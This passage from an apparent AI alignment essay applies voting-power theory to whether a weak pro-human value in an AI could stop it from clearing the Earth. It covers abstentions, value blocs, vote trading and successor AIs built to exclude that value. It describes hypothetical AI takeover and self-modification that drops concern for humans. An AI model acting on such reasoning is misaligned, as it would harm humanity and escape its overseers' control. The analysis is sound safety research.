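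Humans might also survive without the pro-human value deciding anything. Redwood Research's essay suggests that aliens or other powerful beings might pay an AI to keep humans alive. The AI's largest values would then favor sparing people because of the payment, and the pro-human value would be on the winning side even if it were a dummy.

### What if the other values do not care?

Sparing humanity takes so few resources that an AI's other values might favour neither outcome. If they abstain and only votes cast count, the pro-human value decides alone, whether its weight is a thousandth or a trillionth. This would be its most favourable case under simple majority.

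Whether a weak pro-human value decides what an AI does depends on how abstentions are counted. If a proposal needs more than half of the total weight, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A proposal to protect people then fails with a weight of 0.001 in favour and none against. A proposal to clear the Earth would also fail if no value supported it, so the outcome is whatever happens by default when no proposal passes.

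Nearly all the other values also have to be indifferent. A single value with a weight of 0.002 and the slightest interest in using the Earth would outvote the pro-human value by two to one. If each of forty other values independently has a 99% chance of being indifferent, all forty abstain about 67% of the time. If the chance is 90%, that falls to about 1.5%. With a million other values, even a 99.9999% chance of indifference for each leaves only about a 37% chance that they all abstain.

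One reply to Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that sparing humanity would take so few resources that even tiny preferences for or against human survival would outweigh them. That is a good argument about an AI that adds up its values. In a fixed vote, however, a value's full weight counts against sparing humanity whether doing so would leave that value a billionth less satisfied or not satisfied at all. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a solid majority that behaves this way. If 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49%, they get their way under any rule that always picks an option able to beat every other in a head-to-head vote, however strongly the minority objects.

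A weak value has a better chance in a vote when acting on it takes few resources, but only if the values with more weight disregard losses below some size. An agent with limited attention might disregard such losses, but Greenblatt points out that limited attention could also work against people. Human organisations are bad at pursuing extremely minor aims, even those that require little, and an AI might never get round to protecting anyone.

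The AI must also have some concern for people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a sufficiently dominant AI could ensure humanity's survival using few of its resources, but only if it cares enough that letting people die out isn't the obvious choice. The essay suggests that training on human writing might plausibly produce that much concern.

### Something better nearby

Soares had a different reply to the argument that an AI would give humans what they want because doing so would take so few of its resources. Even an AI willing to give up a trillionth of its resources for this might use none of them that way, because it prefers a similar option that takes about as much. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise make some changes to them first.

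A weak pro-human value could win one vote and lose the next. Suppose the AI's other values are indifferent between clearing the Earth and keeping some kind of human population there. They abstain, and the pro-human value decides the outcome. The next vote is on whether to keep people as they are or alter them, perhaps to make them quieter or easier to study. A value resembling curiosity might favor altering them. If its weight is 0.05 and all the other values still abstain, it outvotes the pro-human value by fifty to one, and the people who survive are altered.

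The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that the pro-human value may be aimed at the wrong thing. An AI that cared about "free people getting what they want" could grant every wish that fit within a small energy budget, including someone's wish for everyone's destruction. An AI could also preserve the moral outlook of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. A pro-human value aimed at one of these outcomes would not help humans even if it were pivotal.

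The theory of voting power takes members and their preferences as given, so it cannot show how likely these mistakes are. Christiano replies that people who try to help usually consult those they are helping, which is a reason to think that a good form of concern may not be so rare. But this reply relies on a single example, humans, who have always had to deal with one another's objections.

### When values merge

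So far the weights have been fixed, but an AI's values might combine as it reflects on its aims. The forty independent values that gave a weak one its 0.5% could merge into three or four blocs, and the weak value would then be a dummy, with no influence, as in one of the earlier cases.

A bloc can greatly reduce a small value's influence well before it has a majority. Take 1,000 values with equal weights of 0.001, one of which is pro-human. If each votes by coin toss, the pro-human value is pivotal 2.5% of the time. If 200 of the others merge into a bloc with a weight of 0.2, the remaining small values rarely divide unevenly enough to offset it, so the pro-human value's chance of being pivotal falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹³. It is not yet a dummy, but it would become one if the bloc held more than half of the weight.

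As with one large shareholder among many small ones, the Shapley–Shubik index shows a much smaller loss of influence, with the pro-human value's share falling only from 0.1% to 0.094%. The coin-toss figures assume that an AI's smaller values would vote independently, and nobody knows whether they would.

Values can also merge through deals, as when the members in *Why Not Subagents?* trade away their vetoes. Those members get something in return, but a majority of values can vote to merge without giving anything to the values left out.

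### Leaving a value out of the successor

An AI may at some point design a more capable AI to replace it, or rewrite itself so thoroughly that it is in effect a new system. People who have tried to work out the details of the moral parliament noticed that a majority could then vote for a successor that represents only the majority's values, which would settle every later vote as well.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a hypothetical person, Bob, who wants exactly one outcome and considers all others equally bad. The only decision that matters to Bob is which successor to create. An AI's pro-human value could be in a similar position if the AI's successor would control what happens to the Earth.

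Values with large weights have some protection against exclusion. Suppose the values with weights 0.40 and 0.35 could build a successor without the one at 0.249, keeping their relative weights. The larger would have 53% of the successor's votes and be a dictator. The smaller would have no influence, so it should vote against the plan unless the two agree on new weights. With forty equal values, a bare majority of 21 could exclude the other 19, but a majority of those 21 could then do the same again. If this continued, the sixth successor would represent only two of the original forty. A value whose vote took these later rounds into account would be less likely to support the first exclusion.

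A pro-human value that is a dummy has no such protection, because removing it leaves every other value's power unchanged and sets no precedent that threatens them. Removing it also brings little benefit, so it might stay in place through inertia. But including it in a successor designed from scratch would take some effort, however small, and no vote would require that effort.

The obvious remedy is to require every value's approval for any successor, which would give even the weakest value a veto when it matters most. But a successor is hard to define, because an AI can copy itself, train another model, adjust its own weights or delegate a task to a program for so long that the program is effectively in charge. The rule would have to cover all these routes without giving each value a veto over routine software. Before they knew which proposals would come up, the values could also agree to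 reject any that excluded one of them, but a value that expected an early chance to lock out its rivals might refuse.

*Coalitional agency* gives more reason for optimism. It describes agents made of parts that keep respecting the bargains that formed them, as the United States has continued to balance states' rights against central power. It argues that much smarter agents need not abandon such bargains, because greater intelligence also reveals more deals that benefit everyone. That could protect a value that had something to offer when the bargain was made. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, however, mostly expects a small preference for human freedom not to survive once an AI starts to reflect on itself and modify its own aims.

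### Why nobody would buy a dummy's vote

A weak value with a single concern should be good at trading votes. Most decisions don't affect that concern, so it could support another value on all of them in return for help on the one that affects people. It would need to offer little in return because sparing humanity takes so few resources.

Suppose an AI's values have different weights on different questions, as shard theory allows. On whether to clear the Earth, value A has a weight of 0.6 and decides alone. On which kind of spacecraft to build, A and B have 0.4995 each and the pro-human value has 0.001. The pro-human value has no preference about spacecraft, but its vote settles any disagreement between A and B. It can offer A that vote, which would let A choose the spacecraft whatever B does, in return for leaving the Earth alone. If A gives up only a billionth of the available resources,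 this is an excellent trade, provided that something makes A keep its promise.

Now suppose A has 0.6 on both questions. The same trade no longer helps A, which already wins the vote on spacecraft without the pro-human value. It wouldn't help B either, because B and the pro-human value have only 0.4 between them. A vote is worth trading for only if adding it to some coalition turns defeat into victory. By definition, no such coalition exists for a dummy, so a pro-human value that is a dummy on every issue has nothing to trade, no matter how many issues the trade covers.
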